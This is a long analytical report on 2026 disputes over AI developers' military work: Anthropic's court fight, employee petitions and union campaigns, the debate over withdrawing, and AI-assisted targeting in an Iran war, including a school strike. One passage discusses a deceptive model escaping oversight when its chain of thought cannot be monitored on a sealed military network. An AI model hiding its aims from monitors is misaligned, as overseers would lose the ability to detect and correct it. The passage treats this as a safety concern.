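Many of these people objected only to the punishment. The trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and feared that their members could be next, without any findings or process. Their complaint was about how the government treats its suppliers, and a company willing to sell AI for any lawful use could make it too. Ball thinks elected leaders, not Anthropic, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready. The libertarians at Cato and the free-speech lawyers at FIRE would presumably have defended a company punished for the opposite opinion. The former Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries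 who supported Anthropic do not necessarily oppose autonomous weapons.

Others share at least part of Anthropic's view of the technology. The ACLU has long argued that the government should need a warrant to obtain personal data from brokers, which is close to the issue on which the February talks failed. The 38 employees in San Francisco wrote of AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse" and worried that the punishment would stop the people who understand AI best from speaking openly. In the Washington case, several worked for Anthropic's competitors and stood to gain commercially from its exclusion, which makes their support more telling than the trade groups'.

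The Catholic theologians probably disagree most with the Pentagon. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic objects to such weapons only because today's models are unreliable, so a much better model would resolve its objection but not the pope's.

After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) made the government's case again in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He granted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", and he agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but it does not explain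 why a civilian agency should stop using Claude or why a contractor should drop it from work unrelated to the military.

Some of the Pentagon's most vocal supporters filed no briefs in the Washington case. Palmer Luckey of Anduril and David Ulevitch of Andreessen Horowitz criticised Anthropic in interviews, but neither firm filed, and nor did Palantir. They may have thought the government's lawyers didn't need their help. They also sell software to the Pentagon or invest in companies that do, and a ruling that makes it easy to blacklist a supplier could hurt them under a different secretary.

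### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. Its main argument concerns the meaning of "supply chain risk". Anthropic had argued since March that the 2018 act guards against hostile states and other bad actors. Frazier (2026) wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words tell "a different story" about the threats it had in mind. Katsas's supporters would answer that judges should apply the words Congress passed, whatever its members said in debate.

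A week later, 17 former national security officials, diplomats and intelligence professionals filed a brief in support. They had served in administrations of both parties, although the best known, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, held their top posts under Democrats. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reported their warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". They wrote that no other court can revisit the decision because Congress sent all such cases to this one.

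They called the designation a pretext because officials had announced it on social media before doing any of the required work. They also called it retaliation meant to warn other contractors and AI developers.

The 17 went further than most groups that objected to the punishment. They wrote that a lawful process would have examined the two uses Anthropic refused. They said the Pentagon had not explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully use it, and had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with America's promise that its military AI will comply with international law. This is still mostly a criticism of the process, and it does not say that the United States should never build such weapons. Sullivan had some stake in the dispute, because he was national security adviser when the Biden administration accepted Anthropic's limits in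 2024.

Appeals courts rarely grant a rehearing by all their judges. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the D.C. Circuit would probably grant one here, because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and none involved the Pentagon choosing software during a war. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote, and Anthropic could still go to the Supreme Court if it loses. A win for Anthropic would remove the last label, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

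## Calls for AI developers to stop military work since 2024

Anthropic sued to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own terms. Many employees of its competitors have gone further, pressing their companies since 2024 to drop military customers, turn down classified work or rule out certain uses, mostly without success.

### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy without announcing the change. When reporters asked why, the company said it wanted broad rules people could easily remember, and that the old wording had seemed to exclude work it approved of, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The revised policy still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons or injure people. A narrow exception for cybersecurity would have solved the problem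 OpenAI described, but deleting the ban allowed much more. By December 2024 the company was working with Anduril on systems to shoot down drones.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue, including weapons. To explain the change, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote a post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026). Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

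Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, disagrees. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He has a point, since employees can see when a company violates a ban on specific uses, but can rarely show that it misjudged benefits and risks. Google's appeal to competition is also incomplete. Its leaders knew about the competition with China in 2018 and drew the opposite conclusion, though AI was much less useful to armies then.

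### Protests over contracts with Israel

The first large protests of this period were about Israel. Google and Amazon have supplied the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. In April 2024 employees who wanted Google to cancel the contract occupied offices in New York and California, and Google fired about 50 people. The company said Nimbus was not meant for sensitive military work. That spring about 200 DeepMind employees, some 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter urging it to drop its military contracts (Nover, *Deep conflict at DeepMind*), but Google kept them.

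At Microsoft, a group called No Azure for Apartheid demanded that the company stop working for the Israeli military. Microsoft fired several members, including some who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. But in September 2025 the company cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith said that Microsoft does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

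Microsoft's action is a rare case of a supplier enforcing a limit against a military customer. The company acted only after journalists found out what the unit was doing, which they can seldom do when the work is classified.

### The letters of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees at other companies asked their employers to set the same two limits as Anthropic. Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and says about 250 colleagues signed. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that they wanted Google to keep its Gemini models from being used for surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner now regrets asking for protection only for Americans, because he gave up protection for everyone else before negotiations had begun.

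An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to jointly refuse those uses. It grew from about 225 signatures to nearly 1,000. The signatories thought the Pentagon was making each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed its own agreement within days.

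Google was negotiating a similar deal when, on 27 April, more than 600 of its employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. They argued that Google could not see what the military did on a classified network, so it could not know whether it was helping with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Over 20 directors and vice presidents signed, The Next Web reported. The employees also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up an ethics board that included staff, according to Quartz (2026).

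News that Google had signed the deal broke within about a day. Under the deal, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. According to Common Dreams, Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and must adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, kept control of its safety software. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to the protesters in a memo that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

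| Campaign | Support | Demand | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind letter, spring 2024 | About 200 signatures | Drop military contracts | Full withdrawal |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | About 250 | No surveillance of Americans, no autonomous weapons without human oversight | Limits on named uses |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | Refuse the same two uses, together | Limits on named uses |
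| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified work | Withdrawal from classified work |
| Second DeepMind letter, 2026 | Over 100 | No models or research for weapons or autonomous targeting | Limits on named uses |
| DeepMind union campaign, from April 2026 | 98% in a vote of union members | End use by the American and Israeli militaries | Withdrawal from two militaries |

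The second DeepMind letter, reported by The Next Web, would have let Google run a military payroll or a hospital system. The April letter would have allowed any unclassified work. Only the 2024 letter's signers and the union campaigners asked Google to stop serving an army altogether, though journalists often describe everyone involved as an opponent of military AI.

### The union campaign

DeepMind's British employees have turned to unions to gain power that petitions don't give them. In April 2026, Communication Workers Union members there voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and Unite. Only union members voted, and DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. The unions want Google to end American and Israeli military use of its technology, restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds,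 according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to order a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a union official accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", and Google said it had acted in good faith. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people.

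A win might achieve less than the organisers hope. British law normally obliges an employer in this position to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over its choice of customers, so the unions would have to use persuasion or pressure to win a right to refuse military projects. Some staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing the work most likely to improve Gemini.

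### Resignations, boycotts and Stop Killer Robots

A few people have quit. After Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March, the company told NPR that its agreement created "a workable path" for responsible national security work (Michigan Public, 2026). René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, left over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC reported a wider staff backlash over military use of Google's AI, and the workers it spoke to included some who had recently resigned from DeepMind (Slashdot, 2026).

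Jeff Dean's departure in August was a much bigger loss for Google. He left, along with several other prominent researchers, on the day Hassabis announced he would step down as chief executive to become chairman, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). No public evidence connects either man's decision to the Pentagon deal.

Customers had more success with OpenAI. Its February agreement set off boycotts of ChatGPT, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and renegotiated parts of it. The boycotts' influence is hard to judge because employees and legal experts were criticising the company in the same few days.

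Stop Killer Robots mostly addresses governments rather than companies. The treaty it wants would ban autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over other weapons. Under that treaty, a company could still sell logistics software to an army, or even help it find targets, provided a person properly checks them.

### What the work consists of

Much of this dispute took place without public access to the contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later changes.

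The four companies agreed to build prototypes for "warfighting", intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making, and to refine their models for areas that included "autonomous systems". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, threats and plans. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

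In an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI went further and agreed to place engineers with the military. The engineers could work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations abroad. The Pentagon blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". Two other documents contained a request that OpenAI's model refuse as few military requests as possible. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

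Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge University, told The Intercept that the companies' close involvement casts doubt on the limits they claim to have set. The contracts support her claim that the companies are closely involved, but are weaker evidence against the limits. The term "autonomous systems" can include supply trucks and mine-clearing robots, while the limits on autonomy that Anthropic and OpenAI set for the Pentagon in 2026 cover only weapons. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement includes its published restrictions.

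The documents weaken one common defence of these deals, that the companies merely sell a general tool and the buyer decides how to use it. An engineer who works alongside a military command and adapts the software to its needs is taking part in its work.

### The arguments for withdrawal

Complicity is the argument employees make most often. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative software was helping to make what the employee called Israel's genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Taken literally, this argument would also condemn anyone who sells an army food or electricity. Most people judge a supplier by how directly its product contributes to a wrong, how far it tailored the product, and what it knew. What a supplier knew is harder to judge when the work is classified. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and he is right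 when a company has agreed not to be told how its product is used.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought a theory on which George should simply accept misses something, because George has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Many of the engineers seem to think this way. Their reason for leaving holds even if they know someone will replace them, but it concerns their own conduct and does not show that anyone abroad will be safer.

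Other arguments concern consequences. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that nobody had trained or tested Gemini for weapons or mass surveillance. The researcher also thought current language models were too big and slow to run inside a drone, so for now the danger is mainly that they give bad advice to a person choosing targets. Unreliability is a strong reason not to use a model for that purpose, but a weaker reason for its developer to stop military work, because the developer's engineers know the model's faults best, though they can't fix failures on a network they can't see.

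Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that the technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". According to the Brennan Center, military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets. An army that can hit more targets in a day will probably hit more, and will have less time to check each one. But "automatically" is too strong, because commanders could also use the time saved to check targets.

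Turner worries less about data collection than about profiling, such as using lawfully bought records to work out who dislikes the government. A developer's refusal might matter more for surveillance than for weapons work, because language models would end the shortage of analysts that Ball described. But some capable models are free to download, and their developers can no longer withdraw them.

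The last argument is that engineers have the power to make refusal work, though they had more of it in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says layoffs have weakened employees since then, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists on which they used to organise. Turner thought a hundred ordinary resignations would achieve nothing, but that ten star researchers, or Dean alone, might stop the deal by resigning. He preferred one person to ten because a company can break up a group by offering a few members large bonuses to stay.

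Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March. The New York Times reported that the brief made some defense officials wary of relying on Google, which had already stopped working with them once, but they still bought from the company.

### The arguments for staying

The strongest evidence yet for the replacement argument came in the week of the April letter. That Friday the Pentagon signed agreements for classified networks with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, DW reported. Oracle became the eighth, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. With so many suppliers, the Pentagon would still have had plenty of AI if Google had refused.

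Managers add that a company that leaves loses its influence. Hassabis has said he prefers a seat at the table to formal governance boards, which he expects would fail in a crisis. Turner replies that Hassabis had a seat for this contract and got no binding limit. That is strong evidence about this deal, but not about every deal. Turner himself reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Influence over which projects a company bids for seems easier to keep than influence over how a customer uses a general model.

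Altman said in March that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, according to Fortune (2026). This argument is stronger against a company that tries to direct a war than against an employee who resigns, since democracies let people choose their jobs. It also applies awkwardly to DeepMind, because many of the protesters there live in London and cannot vote in American elections. They may owe something to an ally's defence, but they aren't ignoring how their own country voted.

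Defence investors argue that military work deters war. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens calling responsible investment in defence technology critical to deterring "unnecessary wars". If he is right, a mass withdrawal by AI developers could lead to deaths by inviting an attack on Taiwan. But the United States can have good military AI without every developer supplying it, and deterrence has little to do with Gaza or the surveillance of Americans. Someone who accepts the argument could still ask for limits on those uses.

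### How the effect of leaving depends on the replacement

If a careful developer stops military work, the effect on mistaken strikes depends on whether the army switches to a less careful rival's software or uses none. In a made-up example, an army makes 10 mistaken strikes a year with the careful developer's software. It would make 14 with the rival's and 6 with none, because without the software it would strike fewer targets.

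If the careful developer leaves, mistaken strikes rise from 10 to 14 if a rival replaces it and fall to 6 if none does. Leaving therefore lowers the expected number only if the chance of replacement is below 50%. If the replacement is just as careful, leaving does not increase mistaken strikes even when replacement is certain. If the replacement is reckless and there would be 30 mistaken strikes, leaving helps only if the chance of replacement is below about 17%.

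The effect of leaving also depends on how long the less careful rival needs to take over. If it needs six months, the army makes 3 mistaken strikes in the first half of the year and 7 in the second. The total is again 10, so leaving does no net harm in the first year, but it leads to 4 extra mistaken strikes in every later year.

When the Pentagon has many suppliers, it is likely to find a replacement for one that refuses, even if most of the others are reluctant. Suppose each of the seven other companies on the Pentagon's list had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. There would still be about a 52% chance that at least one accepted. This is the best argument for the approach in "We Will Not Be Divided". Companies that commit to one another no longer decide independently, so a joint refusal can succeed where seven separate ones would probably fail.

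All of this assumes that military AI causes more mistakes than it prevents. If the army would make 12 mistaken strikes without the software, because tired analysts miss civilians, then a developer's leaving never helps in this example, whoever replaces it. Some effective altruists have compared a state with better weapons to a driver with a seatbelt, who may drive a little faster but is still safer. The comparison is weak because the driver shares the risk of a crash, while a state's air strikes mostly endanger other people.

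Evidence could settle part of this debate. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models during 2026, often for the same tasks. Comparing error rates before and after the change would show whether the replacements were worse, and comparing the number of strikes would show whether better software leads to more of them. The final contracts would show whether companies that stayed won any binding terms. The Pentagon holds nearly all of this information but has published very little of it.

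### The debate among AI safety researchers

Safety researchers disagree about whether to work at companies like Google at all, and Turner's resignation gave them a detailed case to discuss. Before resigning, he tried to change the deal. He used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would have allowed missile defence but not autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any times it had overruled the body. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment of it.

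Turner also approached prominent scientists outside the company. At a Paris conference in February, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic from the association he chairs. The association promised to poll its members but did not, and it issued no statement. Turner says its executive director gave him changing reasons, including that Anthropic had already stood firm.

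Turner's case for leaving rests partly on the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which Hassabis, Dean and other senior people at Google had signed. In a shorter account for Transformer, he writes that they can honestly explain how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit. If they do none of these, he argues, governments and companies will learn to ignore safety researchers' future promises. This seems to be his best argument, because it does not depend on whether Google's exit would have changed anything. He grants that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models regardless.

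Turner also links the deal to the risk of AI escaping human control. Developers hope to catch a deceptive model by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a problem. Google's staff can't read those notes on a sealed military network, and he doubts that the military has people trained to do so. A model with hostile aims would then be poorly supervised and have access to powerful people and systems. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to any other company's model on that network. It mainly supports training military staff to monitor models, and safety researchers could help with that only if some of them keep working with the Pentagon.

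Most readers who replied to Turner on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, admired what he had done but drew different lessons from it. One thought the failure showed only that petitions are weak, and that people should work for laws instead. Another suggested that companies might do better to agree in public and stall in private, as Bulgaria's wartime government did with some of Germany's demands. Turner answered that Google had promised to adjust its safety settings on request, which leaves little room to stall, and that its leaders showed no wish to resist. A third reader thought he was too generous to Anthropic, which also helps the military choose targets.

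*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from the same community, calls the story "a cautionary tale" because DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that the military would not use its AI. That condition lasted about a decade, even though the founders had far more bargaining power than a new employee who plans to make a company safer from within.

Only a minority of the safety researchers who quit do so over military work. Biddle contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already doing, with the larger number who have quit because they fear AI may one day turn on humanity. Researchers with that fear often do not object to a well-supervised army using AI.

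### Techno-optimists and accelerationists

Techno-optimists in the defence business reject nearly all these calls. Shyam Sankar of Palantir calls the long estrangement between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon the "Great Schism" and wants to end it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christian Brose, now Anduril's chief strategy officer, has written that when Apple refused to unlock a gunman's iPhone for the FBI, people in Washington saw a "morally unserious" industry that put profit above national defence. That criticism fits Google's 2026 protesters poorly, because they were asking their company to forgo revenue and several gave up their own salaries.

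Effective accelerationists have no common position on the letters or the union. They may dislike anything that slows AI down, but they also fear a few institutions gaining control of it. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai shared some of that fear. According to The Next Web, they warned that "these systems can centralize power," which is consistent with the views of Guillaume Verdon and Vitalik Buterin. Buterin's preference for defensive technology fits best with limits on named uses, because such limits would let a company build drone interceptors for the Pentagon but refuse to build a system for profiling citizens.

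## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the arguments drawn from it

American forces had been using AI to help choose targets in Iran for two months when Google's employees objected to classified work in April 2026. The war began on 28 February, and on its first day an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Supporters of military AI, its critics, and people who blame commanders more than software have all used the campaign as evidence, though hardly any of them have seen the records needed to tell who is right.

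### How Maven turns data into a strike

The main software was the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it as a program for data fusion and decision support. Data fusion means combining what many sensors and files contain about one place. Senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify its top-priority targets and to help choose weapons for them. In outline, the process runs like this:

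1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals supply new data. Intelligence agencies supply files on known sites, some of them years old.
2. Computer-vision software marks objects such as missile launchers, and Maven displays them on a map alongside the older files.
3. The software ranks possible targets, and an officer or analyst nominates some of them for attack.
4. Analysts confirm that each target is what its file says it is. Planners and lawyers check that an attack would be lawful and estimate how many civilians it might kill.
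5. The software suggests an available aircraft or missile, and a commander approves the strike.
6. Afterwards, analysts compare new images with old ones to see what the weapon hit.

People make the decisions at the third, fourth and fifth steps. Maven does not fire weapons itself, so it probably falls outside the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. But the people deciding may be rushed. An officer with an hour and a recent photograph can reject a bad target, while one with forty nominations and a minute for each will mostly approve what is on the screen.

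Language models are a newer part of this work. Claude "does not directly create targets", according to The New York Times (2026), but it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, the Trump administration defended the site by saying that Musk's AI had also helped enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

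### The pace of the war

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly 430 a day over the month.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because analysts had prepared many of the targets long before. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reported that some of the intelligence was several years old. It also reported that planners had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Haste is more likely to have affected these late additions, since analysts could have checked the older targets carefully at any time.

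### What is known about the Minab strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images studied by Amnesty International (2026) show that the building was once inside the compound's perimeter but was later walled off and given separate public entrances. The school's pupils included children of Guard personnel and children from poor local families.

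A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people for a wider report on Iran and examined satellite images, video and weapon fragments. It found that missiles hit the school twice, a short time apart. The first strike hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had gone, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Weapons specialists identified a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile, but it does not mean that the people who chose the building knew it was a school.

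Early death tolls varied. In March Michigan Public reported at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, as Shalev (2026) reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. These last two counts are probably the best available because they are the most detailed and nearly agree. However, the prosecutor works for a government with an interest in the number.

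The Pentagon has released very little about the school strike. The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, an American official told the Associated Press (2026). By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reported. In July, while Congress was also drafting rules for autonomous weapons, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published them.

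### The reported causes

Press reports based on American officials give three causes: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence. Central Command officers created the target coordinates for a strike on the naval base that had once included the school, according to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch. Officers are expected to check old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer imagery, according to a Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The agency had long given Iran's navy a low priority, which may explain why the data was out of date but not why nobody looked at recent imagery.

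The claim about warnings is more serious but rests on three unnamed sources. They told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If true, this supports the UN mission's view that American forces knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, which the mission considered a war crime.

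Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. That does not answer the mission, because a person can be reckless without meaning to hit a school. In September the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense". Neither statement explains how the building became a target.

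Over-reliance on AI is the explanation with the least public evidence. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But software that draws on an old file will repeat the file's mistake. Blaming AI for more than that would require evidence that officers trusted the recommendation when they would have questioned the file alone. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, but it does not show how much that person relied on Maven's recommendation.

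### Palantir's and Anthropic's answers

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be right, since the software did what it should have done if the ignored alerts were part of Maven. But the Pentagon holds nearly all the evidence, so the lack of public proof does not clear anyone. Software can also work as its buyer specified and still be badly designed, for instance if it lets an officer dismiss an alert about a ten-year-old file with one click.

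Militaries that buy AI systems share responsibility for that kind of flaw. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would protect civilians, so they don't get them.

Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He also said that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). His first answer supports the argument Google's employees made in April that a supplier cannot see what the military does on a classified network. His second shows how little was covered by Anthropic's best-known condition, that Claude not be used in fully autonomous weapons.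 The company had risked its government business over that condition, but it did not apply to the deadliest known mistake of the war because people aimed the missile.

The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked why, given that stand, the military had used Claude to attack Iran with "lethal autonomous weapons". A Tomahawk sent to coordinates that officers chose is not an autonomous weapon, but the underlying complaint is fair because software that helps choose targets can contribute to as many deaths as software that fires weapons.

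### The case from speed and precision

Cooper told the public in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". David's *War at the speed of AI* quotes Hegseth calling the campaign the "most precise aerial operation in history". Supporters also credit speed with reducing American losses, and the reasoning is sound, because forces that find a missile launcher sooner can destroy it before it fires at a base. Measuring the effect would require separating Maven's contribution from the effects of air superiority and Israeli participation.

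Precision can mean that a weapon lands where its crew aimed it, or that the crew aimed at the right thing. The missiles at Minab landed where they were aimed, but the target was wrong. Even if AI improves target selection, the total number of mistakes may not fall, because the military may strike more targets. Suppose an older campaign hits 2,000 targets and one in 200 is wrong, for a total of 10 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the military strike 13,000 targets, the total rises to more than 30. Hegseth's claim about precision and critics' claim that more civilians were dying could then both be true.

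### The case from scale

Critics think people cannot properly check targets at this pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made". Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster pace had put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. Both descriptions are plausible, but Minab may not be an example of this problem, because the error in the school's file was old and officers had had years to correct it.

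Some critics look to Maven's earlier use in Somalia for statistical evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm there or made targeting more accurate. The analysis used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in December 2017:

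| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so only around 19 of the 79 deaths are due to strikes becoming deadlier. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could explain both the additional strikes and the higher death rate. Kraus reported that the special operators there disconnected the first algorithms, so some of the later strikes probably involved no AI. The figures are a good reason to doubt that Maven reduced civilian deaths in Somalia, but they are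 weak evidence that it increased them.

The testing company Vals tested this more directly in November. Its simulations included a primary school in Iran, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly treated as a military site in roughly seven out of ten trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result weakens the hope that a language model will catch an officer's mistake. It does not show what happened in February, when the military was using an older version of Claude alongside Maven. It would also be more informative alongside a score for human analysts working from the same files.

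### The case from command and data

Others think the emphasis on AI distracts from ordinary failures of command and record-keeping. TRT World compared Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin". In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

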